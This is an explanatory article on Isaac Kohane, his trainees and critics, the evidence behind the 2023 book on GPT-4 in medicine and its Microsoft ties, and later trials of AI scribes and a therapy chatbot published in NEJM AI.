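# Isaac Kohane's influence on medical AI, his trainees, and the criticism of their optimism

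## Kohane, his department and his trainees before GPT-4

Isaac "Zak" Kohane is a computer scientist and pediatric endocrinologist, a doctor who treats hormone disorders in children. According to *Isaac Kohane*, his faculty profile at Harvard's Kempner Institute, he is the first chair of Harvard Medical School's Department of Biomedical Informatics, which applies computing to biological and medical data. He is also the first editor-in-chief of NEJM AI, a journal on AI in clinical medicine from the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). In 2023 he published a book on GPT-4 in medicine with Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, and the journalist Carey Goldberg.

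Kohane expects AI to transform medicine. Critics say that he and the people around him are too optimistic about it. They also say the group is too close to Microsoft, because Kohane and his book's co-authors used GPT-4 before its public release.

Three terms recur in that argument. A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4, is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next words and can answer questions and write prose. A hallucination is a false statement that an LLM presents as fact, such as an invented drug dose or a reference to an article that doesn't exist. A randomized controlled trial is a study that randomly assigns people to a comparison group or to a group that gets a treatment or tool. Because the assignment is random, a later difference in health between the groups probably comes from the treatment or tool rather than from earlier differences between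 the people.

### Clinical AI in the 1980s

Kohane grew up in Geneva, where he read about fifty science fiction novels a year and programmed a moon lander on a pocket calculator. He told these stories in *Medicine as a Knowledge Processing Discipline with Dr. Zak Kohane* (2024), an episode of the NEJM AI Grand Rounds podcast, whose hosts, Andrew Beam and Arjun (Raj) Manrai, both trained with him. At Brown University he majored in biology and took computer science on the side, as he told The Brown Daily Herald. Medical school in Boston shocked him because he had wanted to be a scientist and found himself in "a noble trade".

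Mentors there sent him to Peter Szolovits, a young professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had just taken over a group on clinical decision-making. Medical AI then meant expert systems, programs that reason from knowledge entered by hand. *Temporal Reasoning in Medical Expert Systems* (Kohane, 1987), his doctoral thesis, argued that such programs lose useful diagnostic knowledge if they ignore the order in which things happen to a patient. He still uses the example of jaundice. If it comes before a blood transfusion, the transfusion is irrelevant. If it comes immediately after, it suggests a reaction to the transfused blood, and if it comes 45 days after, it suggests hepatitis. The thesis included a prototype diagnostic program, THRIPHT, that reasoned about time in this way. Boston University awarded the doctorate, though Kohane did the work in Szolovits's group at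 MIT.

Expert systems did not transform medicine, and Kohane calls the disappointment that followed "well-earned". He recalls hearing Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, describe how machine intelligence would emerge when Kohane was a student. He says it was "like religion" and that he never understood how it was going to happen.

In an interview for about Digital Health's *One Med-AI Won't Fit All* (2026), Kohane recalled that Szolovits had advised him to finish his clinical training. Szolovits told him that physicians did not give Szolovits much respect, and that Kohane would have more credibility with them if he finished. So Kohane trained in pediatrics and then in endocrinology, where the body's feedback loops appealed to his mathematical side.

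Kohane explains his views largely through his first night as a doctor. On the podcast he described a full-term newborn with a collapsed lung, whose blood was bypassing the lungs as it does in the womb. Kohane pumped oxygen by hand for about twelve hours, and the baby died. Two months later, by his account, doctors next door had approval for a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. He blames the gap on ordinary delays over ethics review, equipment and staffing, and on a hospital hesitating over a cost that insurers did not yet cover. This is why he calls himself an "unapologetic accelerationist". He thinks medicine already has many good ideas and is far too slow to test them. The story has a weakness as an argument for speed, because the new treatment turned out to work. Slow testing also keeps harmful treatments away from patients, but people don't remember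 the cases where it did so.

### Guardian Angel

By 1994 Kohane was working with Szolovits again, as one of five authors of a proposal that reads today like an early sketch of the personal AI health assistant. In *Guardian Angel*, Szolovits, Doyle and colleagues (1994) complained that hospitals and insurers build medical software for their own convenience. They wanted software that would work for one person for life. It would keep the complete medical record, watch for side effects, learn the patient's preferences, negotiate appointments with the hospital's computers and run "sanity checks" on the doctors' diagnoses and treatment plans.

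Kohane supplied the worked example, a 14-year-old with diabetes called Abby Kaye. One copy of the program runs on her pocket computer, another on her parents' desktop and a third at the hospital. One morning she is unsure how much insulin to take because she has a double dance class at ten. The program suggests either keeping the usual dose and eating a double snack before class, or taking two units less of the short-acting insulin. Months later her blood sugar falls to a dangerously low 22 mg/dl, and the pocket computer sounds an alarm with an instruction to drink orange juice. When she has not answered after two minutes, it alerts the copy at home and then, if nobody responds there, the one at the hospital. Abby had meanwhile found a candy bar. In another episode the software passes on an invitation to a drug trial, and her parents turn it down because the drug has had too little testing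 in children.

Szolovits and colleagues conceded that experimental evidence for the benefits they expected was "scant", and they cited recent reports on diabetes and high blood pressure as their main support. They had sent the plan to ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in March 1994. A year later, the funding was still pending, according to MIT News' *Notes from the Lab*.

Parts of the idea survived in later products. *Origins*, a history on the website of a project that revived the Guardian Angel name in 2026, links the proposal to Indivo, a system for patient-controlled records, and then to the personal health records that Microsoft and Google launched in the late 2000s. According to the site, those products did not last because getting data out of hospital systems took manual work and no AI existed on the patient's side. The plan resurfaced at a 25th-anniversary party at the informatics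 lab, which Philip Greenspun had a small part in starting. Greenspun (2019), in *Business and software blueprint for a personal portable medical record*, wrote that "almost no progress" had followed toward any of the plan's goals. Kohane had therefore already spent decades with a vision of medical AI that the health system did not adopt, as much for institutional reasons as for software ones.

### The department and the debunker

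In the 1990s an ambitious academic doctor was supposed to work on things like switching off genes in mice. Kohane had "zero interest" in that, he said on the podcast, and wanted a community in which a career in medical computing would look normal. He built a laboratory, then a center, then the department. He has given two accounts of how the department came about. In 2024 he said that he had convinced the dean, Jeffrey Flier, and in 2026 he said that Harvard had approached him about the center and later decided to set up the department. His projects since the 1990s, according to the Kempner Institute, include controlling ventilators automatically, monitoring children's growth, detecting domestic abuse and diagnosing autism. He dates his decisive turn toward AI to the years after 2012, when neural networks began to do well on medical images.

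People who knew Kohane in those years thought of him as a skeptic. On Lee's Microsoft Research podcast, *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, Goldberg said that Kohane had "debunked the scientific hype" for her for about 25 years. When she asked whether the Human Genome Project would change everything, he told her to expect ten years of bad news first. He was also skeptical of IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and that IBM then took into medicine. Kohane says he and his colleagues spent a month or two wondering what IBM's secret was, then concluded, "This is not real."

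Goldberg is Kohane's friend and co-author, and she told her story to explain why his excitement about GPT-4 had impressed her so much. Kohane's publications from the time are better evidence, and they support her account. In 2006, when genomic medicine was in fashion, Kohane, Masys and Altman warned in *The Incidentalome* that tests across the whole genome would turn up many abnormal findings by accident. Doctors would be overwhelmed, patients would go through needless and sometimes harmful follow-up tests, and costs would rise. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 independent tests, each giving a false alarm in one in 1,000 healthy people, about 63% of healthy people would get at least one.

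### Who trained with Kohane

Arjun Manrai is the clearest case of a student in Kohane's "circle", a term that tends to blur students, employees and friends. Manrai took his doctorate under Kohane in the joint Harvard-MIT program in 2015 and was a research training fellow in the department in 2016 and 2017, according to Harvard Medical School's *Arjun Manrai*. The title page of *Statistical foundations for precision medicine* (Manrai, 2015) names Kohane as advisor.

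Beam came to Kohane later in his training. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Andrew Beam* lists a 2014 doctorate from North Carolina State University, on a statistical form of neural network, followed by a postdoctoral fellowship in biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School and a junior faculty post. The profile does not name a supervisor, but on the podcast Beam says he did the fellowship with Kohane and calls it one of the great intellectual revelations of his life. Kohane put Beam and Manrai in neighboring cubicles, but they were separated after noise complaints.

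Atul Butte belonged to an earlier generation. Like Kohane, he was a pediatric endocrinologist with a doctorate in a computing field. Kohane advised his thesis in the Harvard-MIT program, *Exploring genomic medicine using integrative biology*. Butte later moved to Stanford and then to the University of California, San Francisco, where he founded its institute for computational health sciences. He died in June 2025, at 55. In UCSF's *Bioinformatics Pioneer Atul Butte Dies at 55* (2025), Kohane recalled that at their first interview he had suggested several projects and advised Butte to pick one. "I am very high throughput," Butte answered. Kohane thought this a little hubristic but later decided he had been wrong.

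Butte was more openly optimistic than his teacher, and more at ease with industry. He began every talk with a slide full of the logos of companies he worked with, and his research led to at least two companies. But his group's results were mixed. Models like ChatGPT were slightly better than doctors at choosing the sicker of two emergency patients, but on the harder task of deciding on treatment, they recommended too many admissions, x-rays and antibiotics.

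Kohane's other trainees include Emily Alsentzer (2021), who lists him in a CV as co-advisor of a doctorate in the same joint program, and Dan Nigrin, whom Manrai calls Kohane's first trainee. Nigrin and Butte co-wrote a 2001 successor to Guardian Angel, according to a list of publications from SMART Health IT. Their co-authors on that paper included Kenneth Mandl, a colleague of Kohane's, and Szolovits, his former teacher. Lee and Goldberg are Kohane's co-authors but did not train with him.

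Kohane copied his mentoring style from Szolovits, who never told students what to work on. He lets trainees explore and shrugs it off if they fail. The loyalty this inspires shows on the podcast, where the hosts joke that he must want them to stop "sucking up". By then Manrai was on the faculty of Kohane's department and both hosts were deputy editors of his journal, so their praise is not independent.

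### Warnings from the group

The group's most detailed warning before GPT-4 was *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (Manrai, Funke and colleagues, 2016), a paper with Kohane as last author. It concerned genetic tests for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle best known for killing young athletes. Doctors use these tests to settle doubtful diagnoses and to decide which relatives need regular checks. The team took 94 genetic variants that earlier research had linked to the disease and counted how often each occurred in sequence data from 4,300 white and 2,203 Black Americans. Five variants accounted for about three quarters of the suspicious findings, and all five were significantly more common among Black Americans.

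The variants were too common to be a likely cause of such a rare disease. About 0.2% of people have the disease, but the most common of the five variants occurred in 27.1% of Black Americans. Even if every Black patient with the disease carried that variant, fewer than 1% of Black carriers would have the disease.

Manrai and colleagues then searched the records of a leading testing laboratory in Boston and found seven patients who had received reports between 2005 and 2007 that labeled one of two harmless variants "pathogenic" or "presumed pathogenic". All seven were of African or unspecified ancestry. The research that first implicated the two variants had used comparison groups of only 85 and 100 people, neither of which explicitly included anyone of African descent. In the team's simulation of one of the variants, a comparison group of 200 people, 20 of them Black, would have had a 50%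 chance of revealing the error.

Only seven patients at one laboratory were involved, and most had signs of the disease anyway. The greater danger was to their families, because relatives without the harmless variant could be wrongly told that they no longer needed checks. The records did not show whether anyone had contacted the families again. The study did not use machine learning, but an AI system trained on data with the same gap can make the same mistake.

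A subtler problem with hospital records is that they reflect how the hospital works as well as how the patient is doing, since a blood test is in a patient's file because a clinician decided to order it. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied how much these processes affect what the records can predict. The study covered 272 common laboratory tests and all 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated over one year in 2005 and 2006.

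In 2019, Samuel Finlayson, then an MD-PhD student at Harvard and MIT, published an article in *Science* on adversarial attacks against medical machine learning, with Beam, Kohane and three co-authors from law and technology policy. In such an attack, someone makes a small, deliberate change to a system's input data that causes it to give a confident wrong answer. As Harvard Law School's *Medical AI systems could be vulnerable to adversarial attacks* summarizes the argument, medicine is a likely target because billions of dollars depend on its decisions and many parties have a motive to influence them. The article called for policy before the problem spread, and did not count past attacks.

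In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, which he posted with the article, Finlayson (2019) wrote that every author was "very bullish" on machine learning in health care and that adversarial attacks were nowhere close to its biggest problem. The group had no wish to slow the field down and could publish warnings while staying optimistic. Nothing its members wrote before late 2022 can show whether they would be as exacting about a technology that amazed them.

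### The journal he turned down

At about the time of the *Science* article, the leaders of NEJM asked Kohane, who sat on its editorial board, to start a journal on AI, and he declined. In *about Digital Health*, he places this "about seven years ago", which means around 2019, but in the *NEJM AI Grand Rounds* episode, the editors had the idea in about 2018 and came to him some years later. In both, he says he declined because there was plenty of good AI research, but it would interest AI researchers and had too little to offer practicing physicians. He agreed only when they asked a second time.

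## The 2023 book, early access to GPT-4 and the ties to Microsoft

In late summer 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Peter Lee in confidence about a new OpenAI model, then called davinci-3, which OpenAI released the following March as GPT-4. They wanted to know what it would mean for health care. Lee described this in May 2023 at Harvard's Countway Library, where he, Kohane and Goldberg were presenting their book. On the Microsoft Research podcast, he later recalled that he had not believed the claims about the model. He was annoyed with colleagues who he thought had been fooled by it, and worried because Microsoft was about to bet heavily on it. Using the model changed his mind, and he decided he needed a doctor's help.

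Lee called Kohane that fall. Kohane said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Revolution in Medicine with Dr. Isaac Kohane*, that Lee had needed clearance from the top of the company to talk to him and had made him promise to tell nobody else. Kohane was skeptical until Lee gave him direct access, which left him "dumbfounded". He had not expected such a system for about another five years.

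Goldberg, who had worked with Kohane before, joined to make the book readable and to speak for patients. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, the authors felt they had to finish immediately and worked through the December holidays. *New book on ChatGPT in medicine* (Greenspun, 2023), a post by a friend of the authors, dates the book's release to April 15, 2023, about a month after GPT-4's. By early May the book was in its third printing.

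Lee, Goldberg and Kohane divided the chapters of *The AI Revolution in Medicine* by expertise. Lee wrote the first three, on what GPT-4 is, what it could do in a clinic and whether it understands anything. He also described chapter 6, on mathematics and coding, as his own, and David Shaywitz, the physician-scientist who moderated the Harvard event, credited Lee with the chapter on paperwork. Kohane wrote chapter 4, "Trust but Verify", on GPT-4's clinical reasoning. Goldberg wrote about patients, and she and Kohane wrote together about safety.

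### The claims and the evidence

The authors wanted to persuade readers that GPT-4 could greatly improve medicine, that its risks called for testing it as widely and as soon as possible, and that work on giving everyone access should start right away.

Their most quoted number comes from Lee's first chapter. In the authors' testing, GPT-4 correctly answered more than 90% of questions from the exam that doctors must pass to practice in the United States. Lee printed one of the questions, about a 12-year-old girl with swollen legs and blood in her urine a week after a sore throat. GPT-4 chose the right laboratory test and explained that she probably had a kidney inflammation that can follow a streptococcal infection. But Lee did not report how many questions the team used, where they came from or how the team prompted the model.

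*Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* (Lee, Bubeck and Petro, 2023), an NEJM article published two weeks before the book, gives the same figure with no more detail. The figure spread quickly. A Marginal Revolution blog post, *The AI Revolution in Medicine*, quoted it as an example of the model's power, and Business Insider India's *The newest version of ChatGPT passed the US medical licensing exam* (2023) credited it to Kohane. City Journal put GPT-4's score at 83%. Different questions or prompts could explain the gap, but readers of the book had no way to tell. Either score was well above ChatGPT's, which was near the pass mark.

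Kohane's best-known evidence is the case of a newborn he had treated years earlier. The baby had ambiguous genitalia, with a hole at the base of the phallus and no testicles that Kohane could feel. He described the baby to GPT-4 and asked for the next step. It suggested imaging and then hormone tests, and he typed in each result until it reached the diagnosis, 11-hydroxylase deficiency, a rare enzyme defect that makes the body produce too much male hormone. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he would be surprised if one in 100 randomly chosen doctors could do that.

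The case shows that the model could follow a rare and complicated workup. But Kohane already knew the diagnosis and therefore which findings mattered, so the case doesn't show how the model would do with a doctor who had never seen the condition. He has said that people who know more get more out of GPT-4. In the book he judged its clinical performance "better than many doctors I've observed". He also wrote that he could not see how anyone would certify its advice as safe, though millions of families would soon have it.

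At Harvard he described another test, in which he gave GPT-4 an unusual case of a known genetic disease and ten mutated genes, and asked which gene was responsible. It picked the one his group had identified through laboratory work. This test is stronger in one respect, because the group had not published that work, so GPT-4 could hardly have found the answer in its training data. But a random guess would be right one time in ten, and nobody else could check the result.

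To catch mistakes, the authors recommended verifying everything, partly by having GPT-4 check its own work. In an example that also appears in the NEJM article, davinci-3 wrote a doctor's note from the transcript of a medical visit by a college runner with anorexia. The note gave her body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, as 14.8, although nobody in the transcript mentions her weight. A second session of the model, given the transcript and the note to compare, flagged the BMI. In the article, the doctor then gives her weight as 87 pounds, and the model revises the note.

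The revised note that Lee, Bubeck and Petro presented as corrected still contains errors. It keeps the invented BMI of 14.8 and attributes it to the patient's measurements, but a height of 5 feet 5 inches and a weight of 87 pounds give a BMI of 14.5. It also still says that the doctor discussed possible hospitalization with the patient and her mother, though the transcript contains no such conversation. That error could matter much more than the BMI if the patient later came to harm.

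Lee and colleagues also insisted that a person must always review the output, but people miss things too. In the fictional scene that opens the review copy of the book, a GPT-4 app summarizes a trial in melanoma, a skin cancer, for a patient with myeloma, a blood cancer, and neither the doctor nor the nurse notices.

### Why selected conversations are weak evidence

Conversations like these make up most of the book's evidence. The authors shortened GPT-4's answers but did not otherwise alter them, and Lee wrote that they mostly used the first answer instead of asking repeatedly and printing the best. They also included failures. When Kohane asked for the correlation between a patient's salt intake and blood pressure over ten days, GPT-4 answered 0.88 instead of 0.97. It suggested that Kohane might have entered the data incorrectly, and accepted the correct figure only after he pasted in the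 output of a statistics program.

Even when the book uses GPT-4's first answers, its conversations are a selection. Kohane told The Cognitive Revolution that he had gone through "literally hundreds" of scenarios and that only a few had made it in. Suppose he tried 300 and GPT-4 handled 60% of them well. He would have had 180 good conversations to choose from, and the book could look the same as if GPT-4 had handled 95% well. In a preregistered test, researchers publish their cases and scoring rules before running the model, then report every result. Readers learn how often the model succeeds and can see if the researchers leave out failures.

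Kohane said he saw no alternative to evaluating GPT-4 through lots of examples. Researchers testing a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays can define the patients and the right answers in advance, but GPT-4 will answer questions about anything in medicine. One trial is therefore unlikely to settle how well it performs, but researchers could still have drawn 200 cases at random from a hospital's records and scored GPT-4's answer to each.

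Before March 2023, outsiders could not repeat the published conversations, because OpenAI was showing the model only to selected testers and customers. After the release, they could question GPT-4 but not davinci-3, which had behaved differently. Lee got a scolding when he asked davinci-3 to play Kohane in a conversation with Kohane's mother, and Kohane got into an argument with it about the newborn. Both men were sorry to lose this side of it. Lee, Bubeck and Petro reran their examples on the public version and published the transcripts in an appendix. They reported that the hallucinations in their examples were gone.

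### The ties to Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so a favorable book about GPT-4 in medicine was useful to both companies. The authors had several separate ties to them:

- Lee was a Microsoft vice president, and he wrote that studying the model's effect on medicine was his "assignment from both companies". He also disclosed that Microsoft saw clinical paperwork as a business opportunity. In 2021 it had bought Nuance, which makes an ambient AI scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note.
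- Access was by invitation. Altman wrote that he and Scott had decided to give it to a small number of people, and Kohane got his through Lee. Some OpenAI customers had early access too, including Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kohane for The Cognitive Revolution.
- Altman wrote the foreword, in which he called himself "proud to support this book". Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates supplied a blurb.
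- Scott talked to Goldberg for the book. According to Smith (2023), in *Book Review*, he also wrote its closing piece.
- Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft researcher, appears on the title page after the word "with", which leaves his part unclear. Microsoft Research's own entry for *The AI Revolution in Medicine* lists him as the fourth author.

Kohane was also one of two guest editors of an NEJM series on AI in medicine. The issue that launched the series included an article by Lee, Bubeck and Joseph Petro, who worked at Nuance. Two weeks later, Kohane published a book with Lee and Bubeck. As a guest editor, he did not necessarily handle the article, and its three authors acknowledged their "bias as employees of the entities that created GPT-4". But the book and the article share their main examples, so they are largely the same evidence, and readers should not count it twice.

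No public statement about royalties, payment or written terms of access has come to light. The one condition that Kohane described was secrecy.

### Reception and replies

Few reviewers treated these ties as significant. The exception is *The massive potential generative AI offers for health care*, an unsigned review in the trade publication Healthcare Business International, which noted that the authors included a Microsoft vice president and a Harvard professor and were "not perhaps entirely unbiased". The reviewer still wrote that GPT-4 "leaves you slack-jawed with amazement" and urged everyone who runs health care to engage with it.

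Little other published criticism names the book. Reactions came mostly from blogs, trade sites and podcasts, and several of the warmest came from people who knew the authors. In *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (2023), e-Patient Dave, a patient advocate who had worked with Goldberg, called the book the best thing to read on the subject so far. In *New Book Contemplates How Generative AI Will Serve Man* (2023), Shaywitz, who lectures in Kohane's department, found it engaging and timely, but observed that none of the authors seemed to seriously consider a pause in AI development, which Elon Musk and others had just proposed. Smith, who runs a health-data company, wanted more radical predictions.

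Academics wrote more about the model than about the book. In *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card* (Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues, 2024), twelve reviewers from six countries assessed OpenAI's report on GPT-4. They praised OpenAI for setting out the risks at length. But OpenAI had kept the details of the training data secret, citing safety and competition, so outsiders could not judge what biases GPT-4 had picked up. OpenAI also gave no estimate of how far users could trust each answer, and no version numbers to show when the model had changed. The reviewers noted that Google had disclosed much more about its medical model, Med-PaLM.

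They also doubted that multiple-choice exams resemble any real clinical task. Exam scores are even harder to interpret because GPT-4's training data are secret. If the data included a question and its answer, a correct response may only reflect memorization.

Kohane had raised the problem himself at Countway Library. "We don't know what the medical sources are," he said, and he worried that a model trained on a lot of material from Southeast Asia might reflect a practice of medicine different from Boston's. He thought people were too thrilled to mind for now, but expected the medical establishment to argue about it later. In the NEJM article, Lee, Bubeck and Petro expressed no such doubt, writing that GPT-4's training data came entirely from open sources on the internet. But according to Gallifant and colleagues, OpenAI's report also mentions data licensed from other companies.

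The authors had expected to be accused of bias. Lee told the Harvard audience that Microsoft's public relations staff "hated" the project, because a book from Microsoft and Harvard would look like the work of two elite institutions. The authors also worried that readers would take it for a sales pitch. That was one reason to recruit "a real journalist"; the other was that neither Lee nor Kohane felt confident as a writer. Goldberg told the audience that Microsoft had "no editorial control", and the authors' note in the book says the same of OpenAI and Harvard Medical School.

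There is no evidence against this, and the failures printed in the book are consistent with it. If it is true, nobody at either company could order the authors to cut a hallucination or soften a warning. But Microsoft had less need for editorial control when one of its vice presidents was the first author. The assurance also doesn't cover how the authors were chosen. Altman and Scott chose Lee, Lee chose Kohane, and Lee and Kohane brought in Goldberg. Kohane's record as a debunker made him a good choice, but the companies did not have to give the same access to a researcher who distrusted them. Goldberg's presence was also a limited safeguard, because she lacked her co-authors' access to davinci-3 for part of the project.

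Dependence on early access is a subtler problem, because authors who hope to see the next model early have a reason to stay on good terms with its maker, even if nobody asks them to. Nothing suggests that Kohane held back a criticism for this reason, and early access had the benefit of giving doctors a head start on their patients. He and his co-authors could have removed much of the doubt by publishing all of his scenarios, with every prompt and answer, once GPT-4 was public. Readers could then have checked whether the few in the book were typical.

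## NEJM AI and the later work of Beam and Manrai

As editor of NEJM AI, Kohane could ask other researchers for the kind of evidence that his own book lacked. Charlotte Haug, the journal's executive editor, said in the launch announcement, NEJM Group's *NEJM AI to Educate Clinicians About Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine* (2023), that AI tools should "meet the same bar for medical evidence" as other clinical interventions. For a new drug, that usually means randomized trials.

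The journal's format partly addresses Kohane's early worry that AI research offered too little to practicing doctors. According to Welch Medical Library's *New medical resource for all JHU*, which reprints the journal's aims, NEJM AI pairs "pre-clinical" articles with clinical ones so that doctors and engineers can understand each other's work. It also publishes shared data sets for testing models and first-person accounts of what people learned from putting AI tools into use.

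Accounts of NEJM AI's launch date differ. In his 2026 interview with about Digital Health, Kohane put it in January 2023, about a year too early. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Beam, Drazen and colleagues, 2023), an NEJM editorial published on March 30, announced a launch in 2024. That October, a notice for an online event, *Prescribing Large Language Models for Medicine* (2023), still called the journal "forthcoming". The publisher announced the launch on December 12, 2023, and the journal's launch letter gives the date as early 2024.

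Kohane co-signed the March editorial about two weeks before his book came out. He and the other editors wrote that new AI applications would generally have to meet the same standards as other medical technologies, standards that the book's selected conversations did not meet.

### Disclosure instead of exclusion

The editorial also set a rule on conflicts of interest. Beam and colleagues argued that AI expertise is closely tied to companies, and that often only a model's developers have hands-on experience with it. Healthcare Innovation's *New England Journal of Medicine Wades Into Artificial Intelligence* quotes their conclusion that people with financial ties could write for the journal, and even have editorial control, if they disclosed those ties.

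The same issue of NEJM carried the GPT-4 article by Lee and colleagues. According to NEJM Group, its podcast *NEJM AI Grand Rounds*, hosted by Beam and Manrai, had released an interview with Lee a day earlier. Disclosure of the authors' jobs at Microsoft and Nuance let readers allow for possible bias, but readers still lacked an independent assessment because most outsiders had had access to GPT-4 for only two weeks.

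Companies also help to pay for the journal, its events and its podcast. In NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Can AI Accelerate Science?* (2025), Manrai thanked four sponsors: Microsoft, Viz.ai, Lyric and Elevance Health. The 2023 online event brought the journal's editors together with the chief executive of Viz.ai, which sells medical AI. At least eight of the ten podcast guests that NEJM Group lists for January to October 2026 worked for or ran companies, including OpenAI, the medical records company Epic and the AI scribe maker Abridge.

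Some of these guests criticize the industry. Suchi Saria, who founded the company Bayesian Health, complained that many tools transcribe conversations and support billing, but few directly help clinicians care for patients. Still, a listener would hear far more from people who build medical AI than from people who have decided against using it.

### Peer review in seven days

In November 2025, NEJM AI described a faster form of peer review called Fast Track. Scalene (2025), a newsletter on AI in peer review, outlined the process. The editors select a paper, and human reviewers and some of the newest LLMs examine it. The journal aims to finish within seven days, then publishes an appendix with the prompts, the models' responses and the rounds of revision.

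Other researchers can therefore read what the editors asked the models and judge whether the answers were good. Chris Leonard, who writes Scalene, called the appendix "truly mind-blowing", though he describes himself as largely optimistic about AI in peer review.

Fast Track raises a confidentiality question because submitted manuscripts are private. *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), says that editors and reviewers need the authors' explicit permission before uploading a manuscript to an AI system that may not keep it confidential.

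It is harder to tell whether the models are good reviewers. Roy Perlis, who edits a competing AI publication at the JAMA journals, expects AI to help with routine checks, such as whether researchers followed their protocol. In Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Podcast Episode Provides an Editor’s Perspective on the Role of AI* (2026), he said he still wants people to judge whether work is innovative. Even routine checks can fail; in a separate experiment that Scalene summarized, an AI checker found only 60% of the errors that researchers had deliberately inserted into papers.

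### The scribe trials

The first two papers to go through Fast Track were randomized trials of ambient AI scribes. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) reported the larger trial in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*. They assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use its competitor Nabla, or continue as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024, and its main measure was the time doctors spent writing each note.

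Doctors given the AI scribe Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group. Another scribe, DAX Copilot, made no significant difference. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the savings at 23 seconds a note for Nabla and 5 seconds for DAX. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would therefore save less than eight minutes a day with Nabla.

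This result was disappointing for Microsoft, and the journal published it while Microsoft was among the podcast's recent sponsors. Sponsorship did not keep this paper out of the journal, but one paper cannot rule out that sponsorship sometimes affects the journal.

The second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, had 66 participants and used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, in random order. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, the scribe reduced exhaustion and saved about 22 minutes of documentation a day. A slight rise in professional fulfillment was not statistically significant. Afshar and Baumann (2026) disclosed in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the software company gave no funding and that the team bought its licenses.

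Participants in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the drop in exhaustion may come from being pleased to get one. That feeling is less likely to affect the software's records of writing time. The UCLA team also noted that its trial was short and covered only one medical center. It called for longer studies that measure the quality and cost of care, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

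A later, much bigger study also found small savings. It compared about 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with about 6,800 who did not. Scribes cut time in electronic records by 13.4 minutes per eight-hour day, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. The study was not randomized, so it is weaker evidence than the two trials despite its size. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, senior author Rebecca Mishuris said savings this small probably don't fully explain why burnout falls.

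### The Therabot dispute

In March 2025, the journal had to apply its standard to a harder case, a trial of a chatbot that provides psychotherapy. A team at Dartmouth College had trained the chatbot, Therabot, on simulated therapist-patient conversations written by experts, according to Psychiatric News (2025).

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. All had major depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot users sent an average of 260 messages and rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist. Symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

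That 51% compares users with themselves before the trial. Depression often eases over a month anyway, so Therabot's effect is the difference between the two groups, which is smaller than 51% if people on the waiting list also improved. A waiting list is also a weak comparison because people on it get no attention and know they are missing out. The trial therefore cannot separate the benefit of Therabot's therapy from that of having something that responds at any hour.

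Gratch and Essig objected that the trial was preliminary work presented as an advance, and the authors replied. The original abstract supports part of the objection. In it, Heinz and colleagues called for a trial with an active control (a comparison group that gets some other treatment) and for a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy. They also reported that staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and correct 13 inappropriate responses, such as medical advice.

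Few trials of therapy chatbots built on LLMs had randomized their participants, so the study was worth publishing. But "the same bar" as for other interventions is ambiguous, because psychotherapy trials often use a waiting list as the control, while a company seeking approval for an antidepressant would normally have to show that the drug beats a placebo.

### The 2026 *Science* study

Manrai's most prominent work since 2023 appeared in *Science* on April 30, 2026. He led it with Adam Rodman, a doctor at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Jonathan Chen of Stanford. Kohane was not an author. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 series, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Five of the six experiments used written cases and an early version called o1-preview.

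The first used 143 difficult cases that NEJM had published for teaching. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of the cases, and its first suggestion was right in 52%. Since the model might have seen published cases in training, the team compared its accuracy on cases from before and after its training data ended. It was 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

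Other experiments had more direct comparisons with doctors:

- On 20 virtual patients, two doctors graded how well each answer set out its reasoning. The model got a perfect score in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors and 16 of 72 for doctors in training.
- On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 89%. Doctors scored 34% with conventional resources and 41% with GPT-4.
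- On six unpublished diagnostic cases, the model scored 97% and doctors with conventional resources 74%. With so few cases, this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The fifth experiment, on estimating the probability of a disease, used answers from 553 clinicians. The model did about as well as GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more.

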